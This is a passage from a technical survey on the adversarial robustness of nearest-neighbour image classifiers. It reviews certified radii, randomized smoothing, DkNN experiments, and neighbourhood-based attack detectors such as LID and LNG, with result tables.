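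As with ProxC, a certified prediction can still be wrong. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) point out in *Lipschitz Thinking* that a model that is confidently wrong about an image stays wrong throughout the certified region. Stability is still useful to a defender who sees only the received image. If that image's certified radius is 0.8 and the attacker's budget is 0.5, the unseen original lies inside the region, so the model must give it the same label. A defender who rejected every image with a radius of 0.5 or less would never accept a label that this attacker had changed.

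Unlike the conformal guarantee, the proof also assumes that the search is exact. If the search is approximate, a tiny change to the image might send the query to a different hash bucket, so that the search misses the nearest example.

### Results on MNIST by layer

Sitawarin and Wagner tested the bound on MNIST digits with an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short vector and then reconstructs it. They trained the compressing half to have a Lipschitz constant of 1 and added a loss term that pushed digits of different classes apart at the bottleneck, where the vector is shortest. They then ran the neighbour search separately on the pixels and at each layer.

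| Where the search takes place | Accuracy on clean images | Average certified radius | Certified at l2 0.5 | Certified at l2 1.0 | Certified at l2 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels | 96.8% | 0.96 | 81.0% | 40.6% | 9.8% |
| First layer | 97.0% | 0.86 | 80.0% | 35.7% | 6.6% |
| Second layer | 97.2% | 0.78 | 76.5% | 26.8% | 3.8% |
| Third layer | 97.5% | 0.43 | 35.1% | 0.1% | 0% |
| Bottleneck | 97.5% | 0.39 | 26.7% | 0.0% | 0% |

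Accuracy rises slightly with depth while the certified radius falls by more than half. A layer with a Lipschitz constant of 1 can shrink distances but not stretch them, and each layer of this network shrank the distances between classes further. The certified radius falls because the certificate must still allow for an attacker whose change passes through every layer at full size. Sitawarin and Wagner conclude that the method needs networks that preserve distances better. This can help only up to a point, because if a network preserved every distance exactly, searching its features would find the same neighbours as searching the pixels.

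On MNIST, searching the pixels gives nearly the same accuracy as searching the features and certifies slightly more images. Harder datasets require the features. *Provably Adversarially Robust Nearest Prototype Classifiers* (Voráček and Hein, 2022) reports an accuracy of only 48.6 per cent for a classifier that compares CIFAR-10 images with learned examples, called prototypes, by pixel distance. The MNIST results therefore do not show that a Lipschitz network can separate the classes of a harder dataset widely enough to certify.

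A defender could also use the certificate as a detector by rejecting every uncertified image, but with first-layer features and a budget of 0.5, this would reject between 17 and 20 per cent of ordinary digits.

### How loose the bound is

When Sitawarin and Wagner attacked the first-layer classifier, they changed the label with an average perturbation of 1.82, about twice the average certified radius of 0.86. The average smallest perturbation that works must lie between the two. The search may have missed smaller perturbations, and the bound is pessimistic because an attacker can reach it only by moving straight towards the wrong-class example and straight away from the right-class one at once, which is possible only if the image lies on the line between them.

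For Euclidean distance there is a better formula. The points equally far from two stored examples form a flat surface, and the image's distance to that surface is

(d⁻² − d⁺²) / (2D)

where D is the distance between the two examples. If D is 2.4 in the earlier example, the radius is (6.76 − 1) / 4.8 = 1.2, instead of 0.8. The two formulas agree only when D is 3.6, the sum of the two distances, which puts the image on the line between the examples.

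Voráček and Hein calculated the exact smallest change, accounting for all the stored examples and the restriction of pixel values to between 0 and 1. For pixel search on MNIST at an l2 budget of 1.5, they certified 52.1 per cent of test images, where the half-gap rule certifies 9.8 per cent. For an earlier prototype classifier at a budget of 1.58, the exact calculation raised the certified share from the published 34.4 per cent to 67.1 per cent. Much of the difference between 0.86 and 1.82 therefore probably comes from the half-gap rule rather than from a weak attack. Dividing the better formula by L would also give a valid radius for a Lipschitz network's features.

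Voráček and Hein also trained their own prototypes to maximise the certified radius, which raised the share certified at 1.5 to 75.5 per cent. For CIFAR-10 they replaced pixel distance with LPIPS, a perceptual distance computed from the layers of a fixed image network. Accuracy rose to 80.3 per cent, and they certified 40.5 per cent of images against changes of limited LPIPS size. But LPIPS does not limit how far a small pixel change can move the features, and under attacks measured in pixels the same classifier's accuracy fell to 5 per cent at an l2 budget of 0.5 and to zero at the usual l-infinity budget of 8/255. A certificate in feature space protects against pixel changes only if L is also established.

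### More than one neighbour

Sitawarin and Wagner expected larger values of k to be more robust, but left open how to certify them. The attacker has to reverse the order of two distances when k is 1, but when k is 75, many different combinations of neighbours could change the vote, and an exact calculation would have to rule out all of them.

One simple guarantee is that the neighbours stay the same. *Robust Nearest Neighbour Retrieval Using Targeted Manifold Manipulation* (2025) defines the robustness of a search as the largest change that leaves the top k results intact. *Evolutionary Adaptive Metric Learning* (2026) gives a sufficient condition for this, that 2L times the change is smaller than the gap between the k-th and (k+1)-th distances, where L is the limit on how fast distances can move. In a large database that gap is usually tiny. If the 75th neighbour is 3.10 away and the 76th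 is 3.12 away, the certified radius is 0.01 with L = 1, even if all 75 neighbours have the same label and losing one would not change the prediction.

The half-gap argument is more useful when applied to the vote. With k = 5, the right class keeps its majority as long as its third-nearest example is closer than the third-nearest example from all other classes combined. Each distance can change by at most L‖δ‖, so half the gap between them, divided by L, is a certified radius. This rule is loose as well, because it assumes that one perturbation can move the input's features toward every wrong-class example and away from every right-class one. A certificate for the DkNN would also have to combine the votes of several layers, each with its own Lipschitz constant.

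### Building a network with a known constant

Most standard networks have a finite Lipschitz constant, but finding a useful value for it is hard. Multiplying the layers' constants gives an upper bound that is usually far too high. Ten layers with a constant of 2 each give a bound of 1,024, which would shrink the radius of 0.8 in the example to about 0.0008. The usual remedy, described by Brau and colleagues, is to build every layer so that its constant is at most 1. For a layer that multiplies its input by a matrix, this means keeping the matrix's largest singular value, the most it can stretch any vector, at or below 1. Some methods guarantee this for every setting of the weights, while others only penalise violations during training and so do not strictly enforce the limit.

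Khan and colleagues add random noise to each training image and penalise the network if the image's representation moves too far. They then classify images by the nearest prototype in feature space. On MNIST, this combination kept about 52.9 per cent accuracy under PGD at an l-infinity budget of 0.20, while the accuracy of models without the penalty essentially collapsed. But random noise rarely points in the direction an attacker would choose, so they describe the robustness as empirical rather than certified.

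*LipSim* (2023) introduced a certified perceptual distance between images, based on a network with a Lipschitz constant of 1, and also used it to retrieve similar images. Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics*, report that LipSim's guarantee comes with a significant loss of performance on clean images, and question its practical use. Their own metric performs better, but they tested its robustness only with attacks.

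Many large image encoders are transformers, whose standard attention layer has no finite Lipschitz constant because it multiplies parts of its input by one another. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified this way at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

### Smoothing the encoder

Randomized smoothing, which accepts any network, avoids the problem. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) proved the first tight guarantee for classifiers that take a vote over noisy copies of an image. A neighbour search needs a vector rather than a vote, so Wu, Zhang and Huang (2022), in *RetrievalGuard*, average the representations of the noisy copies instead. If every representation has length 1 and the noise has standard deviation σ, the average has a Lipschitz constant of at most 0.8/σ, whatever the network. A slightly tighter version of the argument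 gives the certified radius for a single nearest neighbour:

r = 2σ · Φ⁻¹(1/2 + (d⁻ − d⁺)/8)

The distances here are between averaged representations. With σ = 1 and distances of 0.5 and 1.1, the radius is 0.38. The gap between two such distances cannot exceed 2, so the radius is at most 1.35σ. Increasing the noise level σ raises this limit but makes the images harder to recognise. On Online-Products, a collection of about 120,000 product photographs, Wu and colleagues found that more noise gave larger certified radii but lower retrieval accuracy. Training the network on noisy images helped at every noise level. They also tested the method on photographs of birds and cars.

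The average has to be estimated, and Wu and colleagues used 100,000 noisy copies of each image to do so. This took about three minutes per image on one graphics processor and gave a guarantee that holds with 99 per cent confidence. They smoothed the stored images as well as the query. At that rate, one processor would need about 5,700 years for a database of a billion images. The proof does not require smoothing the stored images, because the attacker changes only the query and the stored vectors can be any fixed points. However, unsmoothed stored vectors may match an averaged query less well.

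Xia, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Feature-Space Smoothing*, applied smoothing to large pretrained encoders, including CLIP and SigLIP 2, which place images and text in the same feature space. Their guarantee concerns cosine similarity. Let c be the average similarity between an image's ordinary representation and those of its noisy copies, and let S = (1 + c)/2. After any change of l2 size ε, the similarity between the smoothed representation and the original one is at least

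2Φ(Φ⁻¹(S) − ε/σ) − 1

If c is 0.9, σ is 0.5 and ε is 0.25, the similarity cannot fall below about 0.75. Ordinary encoders perform poorly on noisy inputs, so Xia and colleagues add a small denoising network before the encoder and a correcting network after it, without changing the encoder itself. At σ = 0.5, these additions raised the average radius within which SigLIP 2's similarity stays above 0.5 from 0.134 to 0.514.

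That stability protects the final answer only when the competing answers are far enough apart. Xia and colleagues first classified ImageNet photographs from 50 classes by matching each one to the most similar of 50 learned class vectors. With SigLIP 2, they certified 85.6 per cent of images as correct at an l2 budget of 0.25, and 81.3 per cent at 0.5. They then used the same encoder to find the best caption for each photograph in the 5,000-image test set of COCO, a collection of captioned everyday scenes. The top caption was right for 67.7 per cent of clean images, but at the best noise setting for each budget they could certify only 29.2 per cent at 0.25 and 16.0 per cent at 0.5. They attribute the difference to similar captions, which leave little gap between the best match and the next. The same problem arises in an image database when photographs of different classes have similar representations.

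## Tests of the deep k-nearest-neighbour classifier with attacks that ignore it

The simplest certificates above apply to classifiers that use a single nearest neighbour. The DkNN pools the votes of 75 neighbours at each of several layers, and researchers have learned about its resistance to attack through experiments. In many of these, the attacker targets the plain network and ignores the neighbour search.

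Papernot and McDaniel ran the first such tests in 2018, on MNIST digits, SVHN house numbers and GTSRB traffic signs. Their networks were small even for the time. Each had three convolutional layers, which slide small filters across the image, and a final layer with one output per class. The traffic-sign network had one more layer before the last. They tried a grid of values to choose the size of the calibration sets and k, the number of neighbours found at each layer. They chose k = 75, which gave 300 votes per digit across four layers and 375 per traffic sign across five.

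The neighbour search barely changed accuracy on ordinary images. The DkNN scored 99.1 per cent on MNIST, compared with 99.2 for the network alone. It scored 90.9 per cent on SVHN, compared with 90.6, and 93.6 on GTSRB, compared with 93.4.

### Accuracy under three attacks

Papernot and McDaniel then attacked the plain networks with FGSM, BIM and CW, and gave the resulting images to both classifiers.

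| Dataset | Attack | l-infinity budget | Accuracy of the network alone | Accuracy of the DkNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | FGSM | 0.25 | 27.1% | 54.9% |
| MNIST | BIM | 0.25 | 0.7% | 16.8% |
| MNIST | CW | none | 0.7% | 94.4% |
| SVHN | FGSM | 0.05 | 9.3% | 28.6% |
| SVHN | BIM | 0.05 | 4.7% | 17.9% |
| SVHN | CW | none | 4.7% | 80.5% |
| GTSRB | FGSM | 0.1 | 12.3% | 22.3% |
| GTSRB | BIM | 0.1 | 6.5% | 13.6% |
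| GTSRB | CW | none | 3.0% | 74.5% |

The DkNN did better than the network in all nine tests, by 7 to 94 percentage points. The largest gains were all against CW, which fooled the network on MNIST exactly as often as BIM did.

The likely reason is that CW stops sooner than BIM. Papernot and McDaniel ran CW with κ = 0, so its images end up just across the network's decision boundary, where most of their neighbours can still belong to the true class. Even if all 75 of a digit's neighbours at the last layer switched to the wrong class, the 225 at earlier layers could outvote them. BIM keeps raising the loss for a fixed number of steps, 100 on MNIST, and carries the image much deeper into the wrong class. Papernot and McDaniel suggest that BIM images pick up some real characteristics of that class, which would also explain why they transfer well to other networks. They did not report CW with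 a larger κ, so the 94.4 per cent may be due more to CW stopping early than to the strength of the defense.

The BIM result is far below the adversarial training baseline. Mądry and colleagues' network kept 89.3 per cent accuracy on MNIST at a budget of 0.3, while the DkNN kept 16.8 per cent at 0.25 against an attack that ignored it.

In *AdvKnn*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2019) repeated the tests with the same settings and added Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing. On Fashion-MNIST, the DkNN's accuracy fell from 90.28 per cent on clean images to 31.65 per cent under FGSM and 16.28 per cent under BIM. Their attack results for the DkNN on MNIST and SVHN match the 2018 figures to the decimal, so it is hard to count them as separate confirmation. They also tested a kNN classifier that searches only the last convolutional layer. Under BIM it scored 2.14 per cent on MNIST and 5.82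 per cent on Fashion-MNIST, well below the DkNN, so whatever protection the DkNN gives seems to come largely from pooling several layers.

### The neighbours' labels at each layer

To study how the attacks work, Papernot and McDaniel counted the different labels among an image's 75 neighbours at each layer. The count fell from the first layer to the last for both clean and attacked images, because later layers separate the classes better. But in the early layers, attacked images had neighbours from more classes than clean images did, and fewer of those neighbours shared the network's final label, especially for CW. This fits the hypothesis behind the DkNN, that the training data will fail to support a wrong label at some layer of the network. The comparison also gives a rough measure of an attack's strength, since an attacked image is harder to detect when most of its neighbours belong to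 the wrong class.

The neighbours can also help a person understand a prediction. Papernot and McDaniel took a photograph of Barack Obama throwing an American football, which a standard ImageNet network labels "basketball". The ten nearest training images in that class, measured at the last hidden layer, showed seven black and three white basketball players, often with a ball in the air. This suggested that the ball had influenced the label. Papernot and McDaniel tested that by cropping out the football, and the label changed to "racket", with white tennis players, mostly on grass, as the neighbours. They concluded that the ball probably contributed to the first label, alongside the skin-colour bias that earlier researchers had suspected.

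### Robustness falls with depth

If an attack shifts the representation further at every layer, neighbours found late in the network should be the least reliable. Asadi, Sarfi and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Diminishing the Effect of Adversarial Perturbations via Refining Feature Representation*, using digits and VGG16, a standard 16-layer network. They classified each image by its nearest neighbour among 200 stored images per class. Under FGSM at a budget of 0.3, accuracy was 69 per cent at layer 4, 45 at layer 7, 26 at layer 10 and 23 at layer 13, close to the network's own accuracy of 20 per cent. Accuracy on clean images stayed above 95 per cent at all four layers. PGD reduced accuracy further, to 18 per cent at layer 7 and 5 per cent at layer 13.

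Wang, Chen and Hero (2021), in *Deep Adversarially-Enhanced k-Nearest Neighbors*, found the same pattern on CIFAR-10, where it matters more. They trained VGG16 in the ordinary way, attacked it with ten steps of PGD at 8/255, and ran the neighbour search at one layer at a time. Accuracy on attacked images dropped steeply with depth while accuracy on clean images rose. With the third and fourth of the network's five convolutional blocks combined, the DkNN had 91.78 per cent accuracy on clean images and 0.06 per cent on attacked ones. The plain network also had 0.06 per cent, so the neighbour search had recovered nothing. (Their remedy begins with an adversarially trained network.)

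The contrast with MNIST arises because digits of the same class look alike pixel by pixel. A search in the pixels or the first layer therefore already classifies them well, and a small change to an image does not move it far in either space. Photographs of cats have much less in common at that level, so on CIFAR-10 a defender who wants good accuracy on clean images has to search the later layers, which the attack has already corrupted. Papernot and McDaniel's three datasets, two of digits and one of standardised signs, were poorly suited to revealing this problem.

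*RAILS* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2021), a related paper from the same group, reports accuracy for single layers on MNIST. Under 20 steps of PGD at 60/255, or about 0.24, accuracy was 85.5 per cent for a search in the pixels, 81.0 at the first convolutional layer and 69.2 at the second. With all four selected layers, the DkNN scored 71.05 per cent and the network 1.01. On SVHN at 8/255, the DkNN scored 35.7 per cent and the network 1.66, though the researchers had picked the layers partly for how well they resisted attack on 20 trial images. The CIFAR-10 result is higher, at 41.69 per cent, but it comes from an adversarially trained network and so does not contradict the collapse on ordinary features.

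The 71.05 per cent on MNIST is far above the 0.06 per cent that Wang, Chen and Hero measured there, also under PGD, with two later layers and a budget of 80/255. The two tests differ in network, budget, number of attack steps and layers, so the gap cannot be attributed to any one of these, and a robustness figure for the DkNN means little unless these details are given with it.

### Credibility on clean and attacked images

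A classifier with 16.8 per cent accuracy could still be useful if its wrong answers had low credibility. To check this, Papernot and McDaniel drew reliability diagrams, which group predictions by their score and plot the share of correct ones in each group. They wanted accuracy to match credibility, so that about 30 per cent of predictions with credibility near 0.3 would be correct.

On attacked traffic signs, the diagrams came close to this. Most attacked images had a credibility below 0.5, and when credibility was high, the DkNN had often recovered the true label. The network's softmax output was much more misleading, often exceeding 0.9 for the wrong class under FGSM and BIM.

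On clean images the softmax diagrams looked better than the DkNN's, but nearly all the softmax scores were above 0.8, while credibility on SVHN ranged across the whole scale. Papernot and McDaniel also searched the MNIST and SVHN test sets for high-credibility DkNN predictions that differed from the official label. In several cases the label was wrong or debatable, such as a handwritten 4 listed as a 9.

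A straight line is an odd target for credibility, however, because credibility is a p-value. Apart from ties, about a tenth of ordinary images should have a true-label p-value below 0.1 however accurate the classifier is, and on an easy dataset most of those images will be labelled correctly. When Sitawarin and Wagner rebuilt the DkNN for MNIST, about 55 per cent of clean digits had a credibility above 0.9, but rejecting every digit below 0.1 cut accuracy from 98.83 to 91.15 per cent. The correctly classified digits rejected by this threshold made up nearly 8 per cent of all the digits. Li and colleagues found that a threshold of 0.5 would reject 47.54 per cent of clean images. A credibility below 0.5 is therefore a much weaker sign of an attack than it sounds, and a defender who can reject only a tenth of ordinary images will have to accept many attacks that score 0.2 or 0.3.

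### Unfamiliar images

Papernot and McDaniel also tested unattacked images that the network had not learned to classify. For MNIST they used NotMNIST, which contains the letters A to J in computer fonts, and digits rotated by 45 degrees. Credibility averaged 6 per cent on the letters and 9 per cent on the rotated digits, while softmax confidence averaged 33 and 31 per cent. For SVHN they used CIFAR-10 photographs and rotated house numbers. Credibility averaged 15 and 18 per cent on these, and softmax confidence 52 and 33 per cent. Their summary that credibility stays below 10 per cent on such inputs, while softmax confidence is 20 to 50 per cent, holds only for MNIST.

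These averages make the DkNN look better than it should because the two scores use their scales differently. Clean digits also get lower credibility scores than softmax scores, so a gap between the averages does not show which score better separates familiar images from unfamiliar ones. A fair comparison sets each score's threshold to accept the same share of clean images, then counts how many unfamiliar images each score accepts.

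Dziedzic, Rabanser and colleagues, including Papernot, made that comparison in *p-DkNN* (2022). The table gives the percentage of images accepted, first for the softmax and then for the DkNN. The attack budgets are 0.3 for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST and 0.03 for the other two datasets.

| Images | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | SVHN | GTSRB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 95.6 / 95.6 | 90.8 / 90.9 | 90.0 / 89.2 | 90.0 / 90.0 |
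| From one other dataset | 20.0 / 23.5 | 77.4 / 41.4 | 52.1 / 32.2 | 16.9 / 28.1 |
| From a second other dataset | 6.8 / 30.0 | 74.8 / 44.1 | 54.5 / 33.0 | 21.4 / 30.9 |
| Rotated by 45 degrees | 39.9 / 43.9 | 67.5 / 25.1 | 53.5 / 16.5 | 55.6 / 57.2 |
| FGSM | 68.0 / 37.3 | 93.3 / 67.2 | 82.8 / 48.5 | 48.9 / 41.7 |
| PGD | 99.9 / 64.6 | 100 / 69.3 | 100 / 94.6 | 100 / 85.0 |

The DkNN's advantage over the plain softmax on unfamiliar images, reported in 2018, holds for SVHN and also appears on Fashion-MNIST, but the softmax does better on MNIST and GTSRB. The DkNN accepted the letters slightly more often than the softmax did, although average credibility had seemed to separate them clearly.

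The DkNN does better than the softmax against attacks throughout, but the softmax is easy to beat because it accepts practically every PGD image. On SVHN, the DkNN accepted 94.6 per cent of the PGD images and labelled only 3 per cent of those correctly, so about 92 per cent of the attacks produced a wrong answer that the defender would have trusted. Dziedzic and colleagues' method, which replaces the count of labels with statistical tests on distances, still accepted 92.9 per cent.

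The DkNN is weak on unfamiliar inputs partly because it counts its neighbours' labels and ignores how far away the neighbours are. It can therefore accept an input whose nearest neighbours are all remote, if they share a label. Dziedzic and colleagues show this with a small network trained on three clusters of points in a plane. They tested it on points centred ten standard deviations beyond the centre of one cluster, and the DkNN accepted all of them at a threshold that accepted 96.5 per cent of ordinary points.

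*Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* (2022) flags an image if its k-th nearest training image is too far away. With networks trained on CIFAR-10 and a threshold that accepts 95 per cent of ordinary images, this method accepted an average of 12.16 per cent of unfamiliar images, compared with 49.95 per cent for the softmax score. The two methods used differently trained networks, so the distance score may not explain the whole improvement. The unfamiliar images were natural rather than adversarial, and an attacker can aim for a short distance as well as a particular label.

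### What an attack on the plain network leaves open

Results from defense-unaware attacks are more informative when the defense fails. A white-box attacker can use any attack that a less informed one can, so each low score is also an upper limit on accuracy against a white-box attacker with the same budget. For later layers of an ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 network, accuracy is 0.06 per cent, which is low enough to show that the defense fails there without testing a stronger attack.

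The high scores don't show that the classifier is robust, because none of these attacks targets the neighbours. An attacker who knows about the search can pull the image's representation towards stored examples of another class, as Papernot and McDaniel did in a separate test. The credibility results are limited in the same way, because none of these attacks was designed to raise credibility. An attacker with a copy of the classifier can also check each image's credibility in advance and send only those that pass.

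## Detectors that check an input's neighbours, scored on fixed sets of attacks

The DkNN's credibility score uses only the labels of an image's neighbours. Other detectors use more information about the neighbourhood, such as how the distances from the image to its neighbours are spaced, or the links among the neighbours. Researchers have mostly tested these detectors by attacking a classifier with a fixed list of published methods that ignore the detector, then measuring how well the detector separates the attacked images from clean ones.

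### Detection rates, false alarms and AUC

A detector gives each image a score, and the defender flags every image whose score is above a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more attacks but also flags more clean images, so a detection rate means little without the false-alarm rate at the same threshold.

Most researchers summarise a detector's performance across all thresholds in one number, the AUC. It is the area under the curve that plots the detection rate against the false-alarm rate, and it equals the probability that a randomly chosen attacked image scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one. If three attacked images score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4 and two clean ones score 0.5 and 0.2, the attacked image scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUC is 0.83. Random scores give 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. A value below 0.5 means that clean images tend to score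 higher than attacked ones.

A detector can have a high AUC and still perform poorly at the low false-alarm rates that a working system needs. For example, a detector that catches no attacks at false-alarm rates below 1 per cent, and every attack at rates above that, has an AUC of 0.99. It would catch nothing for a defender who can tolerate stopping only one clean image in 1,000.

The rarer attacks are, the lower the false-alarm rate has to be. Suppose a detector catches 95 per cent of attacks at a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent, and one input in 1,000 is an attack. Out of 100,000 inputs, 100 are attacks, and the detector flags 95 of them. It also flags 4,995 of the 99,900 clean inputs, so 95 of its 5,090 alarms, or about 2 per cent, are real. For half the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to be about 0.1 per cent. In a laboratory test with equal numbers of clean and attacked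 images, 95 per cent of the same detector's alarms would be real.

### How fast neighbours accumulate

Ma, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*, based a detector on the rate at which neighbours accumulate with distance. If data points lie evenly along a line, doubling the radius around one of them doubles the number of points within reach. On a flat surface it quadruples the number, and in m dimensions it multiplies the number by 2 to the power m. The growth rate therefore reveals the number of dimensions. Let F(r) be the probability that a random data point lies within distance r of the image. The local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) at distance r is

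LID(r) = r · F′(r) / F(r)

and the image's LID is the limit as r shrinks to zero. If F(r) is proportional to rᵐ, the formula gives exactly m.

In practice, Ma and colleagues estimate LID from the distances r₁, r₂, …, r_k to the k nearest neighbours, in increasing order:

LID ≈ −1 / [ (1/k) Σᵢ ln(rᵢ / r_k) ]

If an image's four nearest neighbours are at distances 1, 2, 3 and 4, the logarithms of those distances divided by the largest are −1.386, −0.693, −0.288 and 0. Their average is −0.592, and the estimate of local intrinsic dimensionality (LID), which is minus the reciprocal of that average, is 1.7. For another image with neighbours at 2.2, 2.4, 2.6 and 2.8, the average is −0.117 and the estimate is 8.5. The average distance is 2.5 in both cases, so a detector based on average distance could not tell the two images apart. The second image's neighbours all lie in a thin shell, as they would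 in a space of many dimensions, where most of a ball's volume is near its surface. However, multiplying every distance by ten leaves the estimate unchanged, so LID cannot show that all of an image's neighbours are far away.

Ma and colleagues expect attacked images to have a high LID for two reasons. An attack can change every pixel, so it can move an image off the image manifold in directions along which natural images do not vary. An attacked image is also likely to have neighbours from more than one class, and the manifolds of several classes together span more dimensions than any one of them.

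To save time, the detector searches for neighbours in a random batch of 100 clean images instead of the whole training set, with k = 20 for MNIST and CIFAR-10 and k = 30 for SVHN. It calculates one LID estimate per layer, which gives 26 numbers for the CIFAR-10 network, and a logistic regression combines them into a score. The regression learns from attacked images, clean images and images with random noise of the same size as the attack. The noisy images count as harmless, so the detector can't succeed merely by recognising noise. On CIFAR-10, the attacked images stood out only in the last few layers, and most clearly in the softmax output.

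The test used five attacks: FGSM, which takes a single step; two versions of BIM, one that stopped at the first wrong label and one that always took 50 steps; JSMA, which changes a few pixels by a large amount; and CW. As baselines, Ma and colleagues combined two older signals, the density of training images around the input and the variation in the network's output when random units are switched off. The table gives the AUC on CIFAR-10.

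| Detector | Attack used in training | FGSM | BIM, stopped early | BIM, 50 steps | JSMA | CW |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LID | Same as in the test | 0.824 | 0.825 | 0.998 | 0.959 | 0.989 |
| LID | FGSM only | 0.824 | 0.823 | 0.916 | 0.899 | 0.933 |
| Density and variation | Same as in the test | 0.704 | 0.813 | 0.989 | 0.889 | 0.938 |

LID also beat the combined baseline against every attack on MNIST and SVHN. Training it on FGSM alone lowered its AUC on CIFAR-10 by up to 0.08, but an unfamiliar attack can reduce a detector's AUC much more. When Ma and colleagues trained a detector on the variation signal with FGSM images and tested it on 50-step BIM, its AUC was 0.027. Fifty steps move an image so far into the wrong class that the network's output varies even less than it does for clean images, so the detector ranked nearly every attacked image as safer than a clean one.

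The attacks all used default settings and targeted the network that supplied the features. Lu, Chen and Yu (2018), in *On the Limitation of Local Intrinsic Dimensionality for Characterizing the Subspaces*, changed both conditions on MNIST and CIFAR-10 by varying the confidence of the adversarial examples and building some against a different network. They report that LID had limitations in both cases and was ineffective against the examples transferred from another network. This is a serious weakness because transfer is the obvious method for an attacker without access to the defender's network, and it doesn't require an attack designed against the detector.

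### Training images that influenced the prediction

Cohen, Sapiro and Giryes (2019), in *Detecting Adversarial Samples Using Influence Functions and Nearest Neighbors*, compared two ways of finding the training images behind a prediction. One is to look up the nearest neighbours in the last hidden layer. The other is an influence function, which estimates how the loss on a new image x would change if a training image z had counted slightly more during training:

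I(z, x) = −∇L(x)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

The gradients are with respect to the network's parameters, and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. Training images are helpful if they would lower the loss on x and harmful if they would raise it.

Cohen and colleagues found that the training images most helpful for classifying a clean image are usually among its close neighbours. The three most helpful images for a photograph of a cat might be its 2nd, 5th and 9th nearest neighbours. For an attacked image, the match is much weaker, and the images that best support the new label might rank 300th, 900th and 2,000th. The detector records the ranks and distances of the most helpful and most harmful training images, and a logistic regression turns them into a score.

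Cohen and colleagues tested it with ResNet-34, a 34-layer network, on CIFAR-10, SVHN and CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes of small photographs. They used six attacks: FGSM, JSMA, PGD, CW, DeepFool and EAD. DeepFool moves an image just across the nearest decision boundary, and EAD is a variant of CW. They trained each detector on the attack it was tested on. Their DkNN baseline is a logistic regression on the DkNN's p-values. Their Mahalanobis baseline, which Lee and colleagues introduced in 2018, measures the distance to the nearest class centre and gives more weight to directions in which the class varies little. The table gives the AUC for two of the attacks.

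| Detector | CIFAR-10, CW | CIFAR-10, PGD | CIFAR-100, CW | CIFAR-100, PGD | SVHN, CW | SVHN, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DkNN | 0.969 | 0.868 | 0.938 | 0.738 | 0.952 | 0.791 |
| LID | 0.978 | 0.932 | 0.678 | 0.737 | 0.958 | 0.801 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.965 | 0.947 | 0.744 | 0.785 | 0.992 | 0.945 |
| Influence and neighbours | 0.995 | 0.983 | 0.965 | 0.966 | 0.996 | 0.962 |

LID did badly on CIFAR-100, with an AUC of 0.516 against DeepFool, which is close to chance. The batch size is a likely cause, because a batch of 100 images from 100 classes contains about one image per class, so most neighbours of even a clean image belong to other classes. The influence detector was also weak against DeepFool and EAD on CIFAR-100, with AUCs of 0.772 and 0.749.

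When Cohen and colleagues trained their detector on FGSM alone, using only the last hidden layer, its AUC on the other five attacks ranged from 0.870 to 0.990 on CIFAR-10 and from 0.705 to 0.932 on CIFAR-100. They also tested the detector's features separately against DeepFool on CIFAR-10. The distances to the helpful images alone gave an AUC of 0.998, the same as all the features together, while the ranks of those images gave 0.983. So the influence function helps by selecting which training images to measure, and checking whether they are also the nearest neighbours adds almost nothing.

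The method is slow because every new image requires an influence calculation for each training image. To make it feasible, Cohen and colleagues used a random 10,000 of their 49,000 training images at test time. They say the method needs to be much faster before it can be deployed.

### Graphs of neighbours

*Adversarial Example Detection Using Latent Neighborhood Graph* (Abusnaina, Wu and colleagues, 2021) presents LNG, a detector that also uses the distances between neighbours, whereas the detectors above treat neighbours as a list. LNG works in four steps.

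1. The defender collects a reference set of clean images, attacks each of them, and stores the last-hidden-layer representations of both versions.
2. For a new image, a search finds the five nearest stored images and then the five nearest neighbours of each of those.
3. The detector links the new image to every image found. For each pair i and j of the others, it calculates 1 / (1 + exp(−t · d(i, j) + θ)), where d is the Euclidean distance, and links the pair if the result is above a threshold. Training sets t and θ.
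4. A graph attention network, which repeatedly updates each image's vector using the vectors linked to it, classifies the whole graph as clean or attacked.

Storing attacked images helps because a new attack may produce representations similar to those of old ones. On CIFAR-10 with PGD, storing them raised the AUC from 0.856 to 0.914. It also makes the detector depend more on the attacks its designer had available.

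Abusnaina and colleagues tested LNG on CIFAR-10, ImageNet and STL-10, another set of photographs in ten classes. They used FGSM, PGD, CW and AutoAttack, as well as Square and the boundary attack, which query the network without using its gradients. They chose the smallest perturbations that still fooled the classifier more than half the time, because small changes are harder to detect. When LNG was trained and tested on the same attack, its AUC on CIFAR-10 ranged from 0.840 for AutoAttack to almost 1 for the boundary attack.

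Abusnaina and colleagues then trained LNG on CW alone. On CIFAR-10, its AUC stayed above 0.94 for FGSM, Square and the boundary attack, but fell to 0.631 for PGD and 0.585 for AutoAttack. The AUC for PGD fell from 0.994 to 0.692 on STL-10 and from 0.984 to 0.896 on ImageNet. They conclude that training on a strong attack enables robust detection of others. Their results support this for some attacks, but the AUCs for PGD and AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 are not far above chance.

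LID did much worse in their tests than in earlier ones. The AUCs below are all for CIFAR-10, with each detector trained and tested on the same type of attack.

| Test of LID | Network | FGSM | BIM or PGD | CW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ma and colleagues | 12-layer network | 0.824 | 0.998 | 0.989 |
| Cohen and colleagues | ResNet-34 | 0.982 | 0.932 | 0.978 |
| Abusnaina and colleagues | ResNet-110 | 0.736 | 0.680 | 0.556 |

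The small perturbations are probably one reason, and the networks also differ. Abusnaina and colleagues also describe pairing LID with a kNN classifier, while Ma and colleagues used logistic regression.

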